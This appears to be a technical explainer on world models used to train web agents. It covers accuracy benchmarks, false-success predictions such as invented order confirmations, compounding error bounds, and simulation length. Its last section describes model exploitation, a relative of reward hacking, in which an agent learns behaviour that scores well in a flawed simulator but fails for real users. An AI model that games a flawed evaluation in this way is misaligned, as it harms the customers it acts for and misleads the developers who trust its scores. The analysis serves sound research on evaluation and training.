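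A modest first step would be to choose the examples for WebWorld's reasoning stage by how consequential the action is, instead of at random. A small set can be enough. Chen and colleagues used about 1,500 examples to train a small risk-checking model that performed comparably to a much larger one on safety. However, their examples came from larger models' predictions, so they contain no new evidence about what websites do. For a world model, a few hundred recorded orders, refusals and deletions from sandboxes would be more informative. Where no recording exists, there is no example to repeat, so a model would have to invent the page.

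## How is a world model's accuracy measured, and do the measures cover consequential actions?

Developers usually measure a world model's accuracy on recorded transitions held out from its training. They give the model the old page and the action, then compare its prediction with the page that followed. They can compare the structure of the two pages, compare the wording of descriptions of the change, or have a language model judge the prediction. They can also train an agent on the predictions and count how many tasks it completes. Comparing pages catches only errors that are visible on a page, but much of what a purchase or deletion does happens in the server's records.

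### Matching structure and wording

Xiao and colleagues describe the measures used for two earlier models. WebEvolver's developers checked how closely the predicted page tree resembled the real one and whether individual elements matched. WMA's developers compared descriptions of how the page changed, using ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings.

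Suppose a structural measure gives the share of the real page's elements that also appear in the prediction. After a successful order, the real confirmation page has the six elements from the invented listing plus 30 product recommendations. A prediction with the right six elements but different recommendations scores 6/36, or 17%. If the bank instead declines the card, the shop shows the checkout's eight elements again with a "Payment declined" banner. A prediction that copies the old checkout scores 8/9, or 89%. The copy scores far higher than the prediction with the correct confirmation, even though it omits the one line the customer needs, the banner saying that the payment failed.

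Word overlap has a similar weakness. If the real change is "The page reloads and a banner shows that the shop has not deleted the account", and the prediction is the same sentence without "not", the prediction contains 14 of the 15 words. BERTScore would probably be high too, because nearly every word has an exact match.

Xiao and colleagues found that structural measures give uniformly low scores because HTML varies so much, and that text measures don't separate good models from bad ones when the changes are complex. They therefore built a benchmark that relies on a language model's judgement.

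### WebWorld-Bench

WebWorld-Bench has nine dimensions. Four cover long sessions, large page changes, small changes such as opening a drop-down menu, and sessions that involve several pages. Another four test the page formats XML, HTML, Markdown and Playwright, and the last tests descriptions of a change in plain language. GPT-4o judges every prediction in two ways:

- **Factuality Score.** The judge sees the session, the action, the prediction and the real next page. It gives 1.0 if the main effect of the action is present, 0.7 if it is mostly present, 0.4 if the effect is largely wrong and 0 if it is absent.
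- **Web Turing Score.** The judge sees the predicted and real pages without labels and picks the more realistic one. The score is the share of pairs in which it picks the prediction, so 50% means that it can't tell them apart.

The largest WebWorld model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 71.0% on factuality, compared with 71.3% for Claude Opus 4.1. Its score varied by dimension and was, for example, 79.0% on sessions with several pages but 38.5% on plain-language descriptions.

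The average also depends on whether a model was trained to produce the formats being tested. A reproduction of WebSynthesis's world model scored 73.2% on multi-page sessions and 0.4% on HTML. Xiao and colleagues attribute such low scores to mismatched output formats, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean a model misunderstands websites.

To check whether the choice of judge mattered, they repeated the scoring for seven models with Claude Opus 4.1 as judge. The table shows the results for four of those models, in percent.

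| Model | Factuality, judged by GPT-4o | Factuality, judged by Claude | Web Turing, judged by GPT-4o | Web Turing, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3 | 72.8 | 43.2 | 36.5 |
| WebWorld, 8 billion parameters | 70.1 | 67.6 | 42.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 36.2 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 51.6 | 35.4 | 21.0 |

Both judges rank the models in the same order on factuality. With the second judge, however, the gap between Gemini and WebWorld grows from 0.2 points to 5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ties WebWorld on the Web Turing Score. The second judge did not score the 32-billion-parameter WebWorld model or Claude Opus 4.1, so the 0.3-point difference between them is based on GPT-4o alone and could easily reverse with another judge.

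WebWorld-Bench sorts transitions by the size of the change and the page format, but it has no category for what an action does to the user's money or data. Its test data came from the same collection process as the training data, so it probably has the same gaps, such as very few completed purchases and no steps without a visible change.

### Why a false confirmation can score well

Suppose the agent clicks "Place order" and the bank declines the card. The real page shows "Payment declined", but the world model predicts a thank-you page with an order number and the correct total.

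For the Web Turing Score, GPT-4o chooses between these two pages. Most orders succeed, so GPT-4o may well find the thank-you page more believable. If it does, the world model gains a point for a false prediction.

The Factuality judge is told which page is real, which should help. But Xiao and colleagues instruct it to check for the "main and most direct expected effect" of the action, using the real page as a reference. The expected effect of "Place order" is an order, so a judge that took the instruction literally would score the false thank-you page 1.0 and a correct prediction of the refusal 0. It is unclear how often GPT-4o would follow the wording rather than the real page.

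The judge also has to ignore minor differences in content, so a page that confirms two pairs of shoes instead of one might score 1.0 or 0.7 because the agent did place an order.

A stricter judge would fix these problems only if the recorded page is accurate. Some shops confirm an order immediately and charge the card later. If the charge fails, the recorded page and the prediction both contain a thank-you message, so the prediction gets full marks even though the customer never receives the shoes.

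### DynaWeb's error analysis

Ding and colleagues evaluated DynaWeb's world model separately on small and large changes. In about 64% of their evaluation data, the action changed only part of the page. They compared the predicted description of the change with a reference description and reported a match rate of 97%, but gave no formula for the rate.

In the other 36%, the action led to a substantially different page. GPT-5 scored each of these predictions out of 4, giving up to one point each for understanding what the action does, reasoning soundly about the result, predicting the correct page, and inventing no content. The average score was 3.4. About 12% of these predictions were completely wrong, meaning that they failed on several of the four criteria and produced a substantially wrong page.

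If the completely wrong predictions scored 0, the rest must have averaged about 3.9 to give an overall average of 3.4. About 80% of the lost points would then come from the 12% of predictions that were completely wrong, rather than from small errors on most pages. This error rate applies to actions that lead to a new page, as a purchase normally does. Such actions are 36% of the total, so about 4.3% of all actions, or one in 23, result in a completely wrong prediction.

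The analysis doesn't show which actions made up the 12%, and the published figures would be the same whatever the mix. If those actions were mostly checkouts, DynaWeb would be close to useless for practising purchases, but an agent would lose little if most of them only opened unfamiliar articles.

### What an average hides

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 transitions, 980 are ordinary and 20 are consequential. The world model predicts 97% of the ordinary ones correctly, or about 951. The table shows its overall accuracy for different results on the 20 consequential ones.

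| Consequential transitions predicted correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 95.1% |
| 8 of 20 (40%) | 95.9% |
| 18 of 20 (90%) | 96.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 97.1% |

A model that correctly predicts the outcomes of 40% of purchases and deletions still has an overall accuracy of 95.9%. Predicting the outcome of every consequential action correctly would add only 1.2 points, and switching to a different judge can change the score by more than that.

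Twenty consequential actions in 1,000 is also a high estimate. At the rough rate estimated for web crawls, between one in 200 and one in 2,000, 1,000 actions would include five at most. Reporting the consequential cases separately would help, but even 20 are too few for a reliable figure. A model that gets 8 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 22% to 61%.

### AgentWorldBench

*Qwen-AgentWorld* comes with AgentWorldBench, a benchmark of 2,170 recorded steps. Each step pairs a strong agent's action with the real environment's response. Websites, Android phones and desktop systems each supply about 200 steps. For these three groups, the Qwen team chose harder steps and left out simple ones such as typing into a field.

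GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real response and grades it from 1 to 5 on the same five qualities that the judge used during the model's training. The team rescales the average to a maximum of 100. They also tried Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. The three judges differed in strictness but ranked the tested models almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

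The grading instructions for web pages are much stricter about false successes than WebWorld-Bench's. If the main visible effect is wrong, factuality and quality can't exceed 2, consistency should be 1 or 2, and realism can't exceed 3. Format is graded separately, so a well-formatted false thank-you page can get at most 5 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 14 of 25 points. This is a low score, but a few such scores would hardly change an average over 200 pages.

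Websites were the hardest of the three groups. The best web score was 54.7, by Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 70.2 for desktop, by Claude Opus 4.6. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's web score from 54.2 to 59.6 without training the model. The method first turns recorded sessions into a reference on how the environment behaves. The model uses this reference during the simulation and keeps an explicit record of the current state.

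The Qwen team also tested separately whether the model predicts errors. They picked steps where the real environment must return an error, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist, and used a program to check whether the prediction contained an error signal. A prediction of success failed the check, even if it looked plausible. The table compares the pass rates, in percent, with the overall scores.

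| Model | Web, overall score | Web, errors predicted | Android, overall score | Android, errors predicted | Desktop, overall score | Desktop, errors predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.4 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 79.4 | 70.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.8 | 68.0 | 61.4 | 87.3 | 66.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 51.0 | 84.5 | 60.2 | 88.7 | 67.9 | 60.0 |

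The overall scores don't predict this kind of mistake well. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are 0.4 points apart overall on web pages, but Claude misses the error in 40% of the cases and GPT-5.4 in 20%. On desktops, Claude has the highest overall score of the four models but the lowest pass rate. World-model training seems to help on web pages, where it raised the Qwen model's pass rate from 68.0% to 84.5%.

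This check is the most relevant published evidence, because a model that misses an error shows a failed action as successful. But it has limitations for purchases and deletions. The team kept only steps whose error is predictable from the earlier session, which would exclude a purchase that fails because the bank blocked the card that morning. The check also doesn't penalize unnecessary errors, so a model that predicted a failure after every click would pass every time. The results aren't broken down by what the failed action would have done.

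### Success of the trained agents

Developers ultimately care about an agent's success rate after practice, but this measures the world model only indirectly. Xiao and colleagues note that it also depends on the quality of the agent's other parts.

Developers can reduce this problem by changing only the simulator. The Qwen team trained the same agent in two simulators, a general model (Qwen3.6-Plus) and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen-AgentWorld. The tasks included scheduling, sorting email and managing files. The table shows the agent's scores on two benchmarks and each simulator's own average on AgentWorldBench.

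| Simulator used for training | Simulator's AgentWorldBench score | Agent on Claw-Eval | Agent on QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 58.7 | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The more accurate simulator produced the better agent, but two simulators are too few to establish a pattern. The scores also don't show whether the simulator was right about the emails and files the agent deleted.

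Long and colleagues used a more direct test. They let an agent complete tasks in a simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They tested two text games, ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (science laboratory tasks). A "prompted model" is a language model that simulates the game from a description and the session so far.

| Game and simulator | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed in the real game | Success when the agent plays the real game |
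|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 97% | 3% | 93% |
| ALFWorld, with reference work and state record | 88% | 85% | 93% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 92.5% | 45% | 85% |
| SciWorld, with reference work and state record | 87.5% | 60% | 85% |

In one ALFWorld session, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The prompted model responded as if the object were now in place, and every later response was consistent with that. The agent completed the task in the simulation, but in the real game the object never left its inventory. A world model that accepts a declined card could fail in the same way, showing a thank-you page, an order history and an empty basket that are consistent with each other but wrong.

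### A proposed test

A suitable test for consequential actions, like the one proposed below, would compare records as well as pages. WebWorld-Bench, AgentWorldBench and DynaWeb's error analysis don't compare records. The replay test by Long and colleagues comes closer, but it covers text games and compares task success. Other published benchmarks may do more.

1. Reset a self-hosted shop to a known state and save a copy of its database.
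2. Click "Place order" in this sandbox, and list every record that changed.
3. Give the world model the same page, session history and click.
4. In both environments, open the order history, the basket and the account settings. The world model has no database, so these pages are the only way to find out what it has treated as true since the click.
5. Turn the predicted pages into a list of record changes and compare it with the real list.

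The developer would repeat this with different hidden conditions, such as a declined card, a sold-out item or an expired session. The same test works for deletions and form submissions. Some of the tools already exist. AndroidWorld judges agents by the data stored on the phone, and the method by Long and colleagues makes the world model list its state changes alongside each response.

Two figures should be reported separately:

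$$\text{false-success rate} = \frac{\text{actions that failed in the sandbox but succeeded in the world model}}{\text{actions that failed in the sandbox}}$$

$$\text{missed side effects} = \frac{\text{real record changes that the predicted pages don't show}}{\text{real record changes that the user could look up}}$$

In tests of predictive guardrails, recall is the share of risky outcomes that a guardrail catches. The equivalent here is 100% minus the false-success rate.

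Suppose the sandbox accepts 300 orders and refuses 100. The world model predicts success for 295 of the accepted orders and 60 of the refused ones. Its accuracy is 335 out of 400, or 84%, and its false-success rate is 60%. The developer should also report false refusals (5 of 300 here), because a model that predicted failure for every order would have a false-success rate of zero.

Each accepted order also changes four records that the customer could look up: a new order, a charge, a saved address and a newsletter subscription from a box ticked by default. If the predicted pages show the order and the charge but never the address or the subscription, the model misses 610 of 1,200 changes (51%), with 590 on the orders it accepted and 20 on the five it refused. An agent practising in this model would have no reason to learn to untick the newsletter box.

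Some failures can't be predicted from the page, so it is unfair to count each of them as a mistake. The test should treat two situations differently:

- **The session contains a clue**, such as a card that has expired. The model should predict the refusal every time.
- **The session contains no clue.** The bank may have blocked the card that morning, for example, which no page in the session shows. The developer can sample many predictions from the same page and compare frequencies. If the sandbox declines 3% of such orders, about 3% of the predictions should be refusals.

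The number of refused orders matters more than the total number of orders. If the world model makes no false-success errors on 300 refused orders with a clue, its true error rate is probably below 1%. With no errors on only 20 such orders, it could still have a rate of about 14%. A sandbox can produce 300 refusals without charging anyone, but a good result on one shop's checkout may not carry over to a shop built differently.

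## How do prediction errors grow over a long simulated session?

The accuracy figures for DynaWeb and WebWorld describe single predictions made from real pages. In a practice session, a world model may have to predict ten or twenty pages in a row, and every prediction after the first is based on pages it generated itself.

Suppose the agent puts one pair of walking shoes in the basket, but the world model predicts a basket page showing "Quantity: 2". The checkout and confirmation pages then show a total of 189.80 instead of 94.90. The agent has practised on the wrong order, even though each later prediction is correct given the page before it.

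The model also tends to make more mistakes as the session goes on. It learned from real pages, but here it predicts each page from its own earlier ones, which may lack an address or contain a link that no real shop would show. The further these pages stray from the training data, the less reliable the next prediction becomes. Researchers call the combined effect compounding error.

### The simulation lemma

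Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, worked out how much damage an imperfect model can do. Their result, now called the simulation lemma, limits the gap between the reward a policy earns in the model and the reward it would earn in reality. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives this version, for rewards between 0 and 1:

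$$\left|V(\pi,\hat{M}) - V(\pi,M)\right| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat{T},T)\big]$$

$V$ is the expected total discounted reward of policy $\pi$, in the real environment $M$ or in the model $\hat M$. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model's rule $\hat T$ and the real rule $T$ give to any outcome. If a shop declines 3% of orders and the world model never declines one, TV for the click that places an order is 0.03. The expectation averages over the situations the policy meets in the model.

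$1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. The lemma squares it, so the possible gap grows quadratically with the horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Doubling the length of a session doubles both the number of steps where an error can occur and the number of later rewards each error can affect. With an average error of 0.01 and a horizon of 10 steps, the gap is at most 1.8 out of a possible total reward of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, the bound is 198, which guarantees nothing because the total reward can't exceed 100.

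Web agents usually get one score at the end of a session instead of a reward at every step. For that case, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives a bound that grows only in proportion to the number of steps $H$:

$$\text{error in the expected score} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{eval}} + \min(1,\; H\,\varepsilon_{\text{sim}})$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is the model's error per step and $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$ is the error of the judge that scores the result. With an error of 0.06 per step, the second term reaches 0.3 after five steps and its maximum of 1 after 17.

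These are worst cases, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves on the original lemma by showing that the gap grows less than proportionally with the model's error, roughly because a session that has already gone off track can't go off track again. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the dependence on the horizon as structurally tight, meaning that sharper mathematics won't remove it, and concludes that improvements have to come from how developers train the model.

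### Choosing the length of a simulation

If long simulations are unreliable, a developer could make them very short, but then the agent hardly gets to practise. Janner and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula for branched rollouts, the short simulations that start from recorded real states. In simplified form, it is

$$\eta \;\ge\; \eta_{\text{branch}} - 2\,r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

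where $\eta$ is the real reward, $\eta_{\text{branch}}$ the reward in the simulation, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward for one step and $k$ the number of simulated steps. The policy shift $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how differently the current agent acts from the agent that made the recordings, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the world model's error when the current agent uses it.

As $k$ grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks because the current agent follows its own policy for more steps, and the second term grows because the model's errors add up. The table gives the value of the brackets for a discount of 0.9 and a policy shift of 0.1, both invented.

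| Simulated steps | Model error 1% | Model error 6% | Model error 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 25.2 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

The best length is about 22 steps when the model error is 1% and five steps when it is 6%. At 12%, the developer does best not to use the model. Most of these penalties are too large to guarantee anything, because the total reward can't exceed 10, but they still show how quickly the best length falls as the model gets worse.

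An earlier version of the bound assumed that the model's error would rise sharply whenever the agent's behaviour changed, so the best number of simulated steps was zero, whatever the model's quality. Janner and colleagues then measured the rise and found that models trained on more data lost less accuracy when the policy changed. Web recordings probably contain few purchases, so a world model may lose accuracy fastest when an agent that used to stop at the basket starts to place orders.

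Simulations can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that in the extreme case a policy learns to maximize only the immediate reward. In a simulated shop that gives a reward only at the confirmation page, an agent that starts six clicks away and gets three steps can't earn any reward, whatever it chooses.

### A calculation with DynaWeb's error rates

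The error rates that Ding and colleagues published for DynaWeb allow a rough estimate for the web. About 36% of actions led to a new page, and the model got 12% of those completely wrong. For the other 64%, its description of the change failed to match the reference in 3% of cases. Together that is

$$0.36 \times 0.12 + 0.64 \times 0.03 \approx 0.062$$

or about 6% of steps. If each step goes wrong independently of the others, the share of sessions without a bad step falls like this:

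| Steps simulated | Sessions still sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 28% |
| 30 | 14% |

This calculation mixes two metrics. A description that doesn't match the reference may be only slightly wrong, whereas the 12% are pages that GPT-5 judged substantially wrong. If only those pages count as errors, 80% of sessions are still sound after five steps and 27% after thirty.

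The assumption of independence matters more. Errors probably cluster on unfamiliar sites, and if they all fell in one session out of 16, about 94% of sessions would be sound at any length. If they were spread as evenly as possible, about 69% of five-step sessions would be sound, and every thirty-step session would contain an error. The 6% also comes from predictions based on real pages, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the model is after its first bad page, or after several pages with small flaws that nobody counted as errors.

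### Real history or the model's own

A developer can test a world model on a long session by giving it the real pages up to some point and having it predict the next one, or by having it predict each page from its own earlier output, as it would when an agent practises in it. Only the second test can show whether errors compound.

WebWorld's long-horizon score is the average grade for single predictions made late in real sessions. Xiao and colleagues selected recorded sessions of more than ten steps and gave the model the full interaction history as input. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 77.0% on factuality, higher than its overall average of 71.0%. A long real history contains useful clues, such as what the agent put in the basket, but a long simulated history also contains the model's mistakes.

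In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on small language models they had trained to simulate text environments. For single steps, they counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. For whole sessions, they let an agent act in the simulation and then replayed its actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. The table shows averages over seven agents, with a simulator built on Qwen2.5-7B.

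| Environment | Single steps correct | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

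The first two environments are far simpler than the web, and Li and colleagues helped their simulators by giving them a full description of the starting state. That description can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The WebShop simulator got no such description. In a real shop, the equivalent hidden information would be the stock records and the card's status at the bank.

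WebShop is the most relevant case because its sessions end when the agent checks out. The agents' success rate was only slightly higher in the simulation than in the replay, which suggests that few purchases succeeded only in the simulation. The larger problem was that agents succeeded less often in the simulation than in the real environment. But cards can't be declined in WebShop, so these results don't cover refused orders.

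Li and colleagues attribute the drift in WebShop mainly to the variety of its search results. When they started the simulation from real results, the consistency ratio with GPT-4o as the agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%. A developer could do the same for live sites by running the search on the real site, since searching doesn't purchase anything, and simulating the steps that follow.

Simulators also drift when used with an agent they weren't trained on. A SciWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's sessions had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of sessions from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. This is an example of the policy shift in Janner and colleagues' formula. The shift should also grow in DynaWeb, because its agent changes during training while the world model stays fixed.

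### Does practice on simulated sessions alone work?

Ding and colleagues trained agents with different limits on simulated session length. The success rate peaked when sessions averaged four to five steps. In shorter sessions the agents often couldn't complete a task, and in longer ones the model's errors degraded the training signal. The peak would probably move with a better world model, or with tasks that need more steps.

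They also varied the share of real expert sessions in the training data. Agents trained with none tended to do worse than the baseline, which had only imitated recorded sessions. Agents trained with about 40% clearly beat it, and larger shares added little. Mixing in real sessions is probably a weaker correction for purchases, because sessions from live sites would usually stop just before the step that most needs correcting.

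Gao and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They claim that simulated sessions can match or beat real ones, and the two kinds of data worked equally well when both agents had the same warm-up. Li and colleagues also found little difference when they trained agents on 1,000 successful sessions from either source. The three experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | DynaWeb | WebSynthesis | *From Word to World* |
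|---|---|---|---|
| Agent before the simulated practice | Already trained on real web sessions | General model with a warm-up on real page changes | General model |
| Simulated sessions used | Successes and failures | Highly rated paths, and mistakes with corrections | Successes only |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Imitation |
| Comparison | Agent that only imitated real sessions | Agents trained on other groups' data | Agent trained on as many real sessions |
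| Result with simulated sessions only | Worse | Equal or better | About equal |

The agents' starting points probably explain much of the difference in results between WebSynthesis and DynaWeb. The general model in WebSynthesis solved 2.24% of tasks before any training, so almost any competent example would help it. DynaWeb's agent had already learned the basics from real sessions, and flawed simulations could make it worse.

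The effect of these errors also depends on the training method. An agent trained by imitation learns which action to take on a given page, and a sensible click is still sensible if the page contains a few invented links. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the score at the end of the session, and one bad page can make a good attempt score as a failure, or a bad one as a success. Filtering also removes many sessions that drifted into nonsense, but not those with a convincing false confirmation.

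In a 2025 preprint, Gao and colleagues name compounding errors as an obstacle to reinforcement learning in a web world model. DynaWeb used this method half a year later, but the two groups may not disagree much.

### Why purchases and long forms suffer most

Buying the walking shoes might take nine steps: search, open the product page, choose a size, add to the basket, open the basket, go to the checkout, confirm the address, choose a delivery method and place the order. If the simulation starts at the search, the agent reaches the final click after eight predicted pages. With a 6% error rate per step, about 60% of sessions are still free of errors at that point.

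The final click is also harder to predict than most. Placing an order normally leads to a new page, and the model gets 12% of new pages completely wrong. Only about 53% of sessions would therefore be sound through the confirmation, compared with 97% for opening a menu on a real page. The 53% estimate assumes that order pages are no harder than other new pages, which nobody has measured. Ding and colleagues also expect errors on new pages to carry over into later steps more often.

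Early mistakes also matter more in a purchase or a long form than in ordinary browsing, because baskets and forms carry the agent's earlier actions forward. If an agent is reading news and the world model invents a headline on the second page, the fifth page is probably unaffected. But a date of birth typed on the first page of a visa application appears again on the review page. If the world model has changed the date by then, an agent that checks the page will go back to correct an entry that was right, while one that doesn't check will submit the form with the wrong date. If the judge misses the error too, the agent learns that it doesn't need to check.

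Deletions and messages often take only two or three clicks, so errors have less time to build up first. The difficulty is keeping later pages consistent with these actions. An agent that deletes an old delivery address on the second page may open the address list again on the tenth, and a model that receives only the latest page probably has no record of the deletion by then.

### Keeping a simulation on track

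The simplest way to reduce these errors in a simulated purchase is to start from a checkout recorded in a real session that stopped before the last click. The world model then has to predict one or two pages instead of nine, and by the same rough arithmetic the chance of a sound confirmation page rises from 53% to 88%.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that such methods use the same recordings to train the model and to supply the starting points for simulations. Simulations therefore begin in situations where the model is relatively accurate. But recordings that stop before the last click don't show what happens after it, so examples of that would have to come from a sandbox.

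Short simulations can also hide consequences. If a box ticked by default starts a monthly subscription, the agent may find out only when it opens its account page a few steps after the confirmation, and only if the world model has kept track of the subscription.

A developer can vary the length of a simulated session according to how reliable the model seems, rather than fixing it in advance. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* extends the method by Janner and colleagues in this way. On the web, the developer could sample the next page several times and end the session if the samples disagree about something important, such as the total. This would catch errors that vary between samples but miss consistent ones, such as never predicting a declined card.

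*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, mentions models that predict a whole sequence of states at once, so they don't take their own output as input. These models need the full list of actions in advance, which makes them a poor fit for browsing, where an agent usually has to read each page before choosing the next click. Another approach, which Janner and colleagues cite from earlier work, is to train the model on its own outputs so that its training includes flawed input.

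State tracking addresses the basket directly. The world model keeps a short record beside the page, updates it after every action and consults it before writing the next page, as in the method by Long and colleagues. For the shoe order, the record might look like this:

```
basket:        walking shoes, size 42, quantity 1
total:         94.90
address:       14 Mill Lane
card:          Visa ending 4417, expired
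subscriptions: none
```

With this record, the model can leave the address off one page and still put it on the next. The developer can also fill in hidden facts at the start, such as the expired card, as Li and colleagues did when they gave their simulators the contents of closed drawers. An ordinary program can then compare each predicted checkout with the record and end the session if the total or quantity has changed without an action to explain it. However, if the model writes a wrong quantity into the record, the mistake lasts for the rest of the session, and the program won't detect it because the checkout will match the record.

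## Do agents learn to exploit a world model's mistakes?

An agent trained in a world model learns to repeat whatever scored well there, including actions that the model wrongly predicts would succeed on the real site. Researchers call this model exploitation. Ordinary prediction errors can help or hurt an agent more or less at random, but exploitation steers the agent towards the errors that raise its score.

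*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real environment. This definition concerns which policy performs better, unlike the accuracy measures that developers usually report.

### Ordering at once or checking first

Suppose two agents are buying the walking shoes from the invented checkout. One clicks "Place order" as soon as it can. The other reads the total and corrects any mistakes in the basket before ordering. The success rates are invented.

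| Policy | Success in the world model | Success in the real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Orders at once | 95% | 70% |
| Checks the total first | 90% | 90% |

The real shop sometimes adds gift wrapping or keeps an old item in the basket, and an order with the wrong total counts as a failure. The world model never does either, so checking the order there has no benefit, and the extra steps occasionally make the agent run out of time. Training in the model therefore selects the agent that orders at once, which fails three times as often in the real shop.

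Reinforcement learning would gradually train the policy to order at once. If the policy does so in a share $p$ of its sessions, its success rate is $0.90 + 0.05p$ in the model and $0.90 - 0.20p$ in the shop.

| Share of sessions with an immediate order | Success in the world model | Success in the real shop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 88% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 80% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 72% |

The simulated score rises steadily, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the problem. Testing the world model on recorded sessions might not reveal it either, because if the recordings came from an agent that checks the total, the world model predicts that agent's success rate exactly.

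A less accurate model could have trained a better agent. If it had estimated a success rate of 60% for the policy that checks and 50% for the other, it would have greatly underestimated both, but training would have selected the policy that checks. Overestimating success is also harmless if it raises every policy's score by the same amount, but it is dangerous if it raises the scores of careless policies more than those of careful ones.

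### Why some exploitation is unavoidable

In the notation used for the simulation lemma, a world model $\hat M$ is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set under consideration such that

$$V(\pi, M) > V(\pi', M) \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi', \hat M) > V(\pi, \hat M)$$

where $M$ is the real environment and $V$ the expected total discounted reward.

The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that every imperfect world model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, with two exceptions. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any direction, without the policy leaving the set. The exceptions are when all the policies earn the same reward, in the model or in reality, and when the model ranks all the policies exactly as reality does.

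The proof compares a policy with slightly changed versions of it. If a change raises expected reward in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are an exploitable pair. Ordering at once slightly more often is such a change, since each extra percentage point adds 0.05 points in the model and subtracts 0.20 in the shop. The model has no such pairs only if, at every policy in the open set, the changes that raise expected reward in the model are the same ones that raise it in reality. The paper proves that the two rankings of policies must then be identical.

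The theorem still applies when training is restricted to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, or to policies that almost always choose the same action on a given page. It might not apply to a short, fixed list of candidate agents. Earlier work on reward hacking, in which the reward function is wrong instead of the transition model, showed that a safe imperfect reward function exists for almost any finite list of policies. But the paper shows by counterexample that the same conditions don't guarantee a safe imperfect world model.

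The theorem's assumptions don't hold for web agents. It requires finitely many states and actions and an agent that sees the full state, but a web agent sees only the page. The paper leaves partially observable environments to future work.

A language-model policy probably doesn't satisfy the open-subset condition either, because even 8 billion parameters are too few to set the probability of every action on every possible page independently. But the argument about small changes also works for changes to the parameters. A single adjustment that raises the simulated score and lowers the real one is enough to make exploitation possible, and a trained world model very likely allows at least one.

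However, the theorem proves only that an exploitable pair of policies exists. The difference between the two may be negligible, and training may never move an agent from the better one to the worse one, so the agent's loss in practice has to be measured.

### A safe planning horizon

To ignore negligible cases, the paper introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if two policies exist that the model and reality rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this can't happen as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

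$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's largest error over all states and actions, measured as the total variation distance between its predictions and reality. The table gives the safe horizon, in steps, for two tolerances.

| Worst error $\delta$ | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
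| 0.01 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
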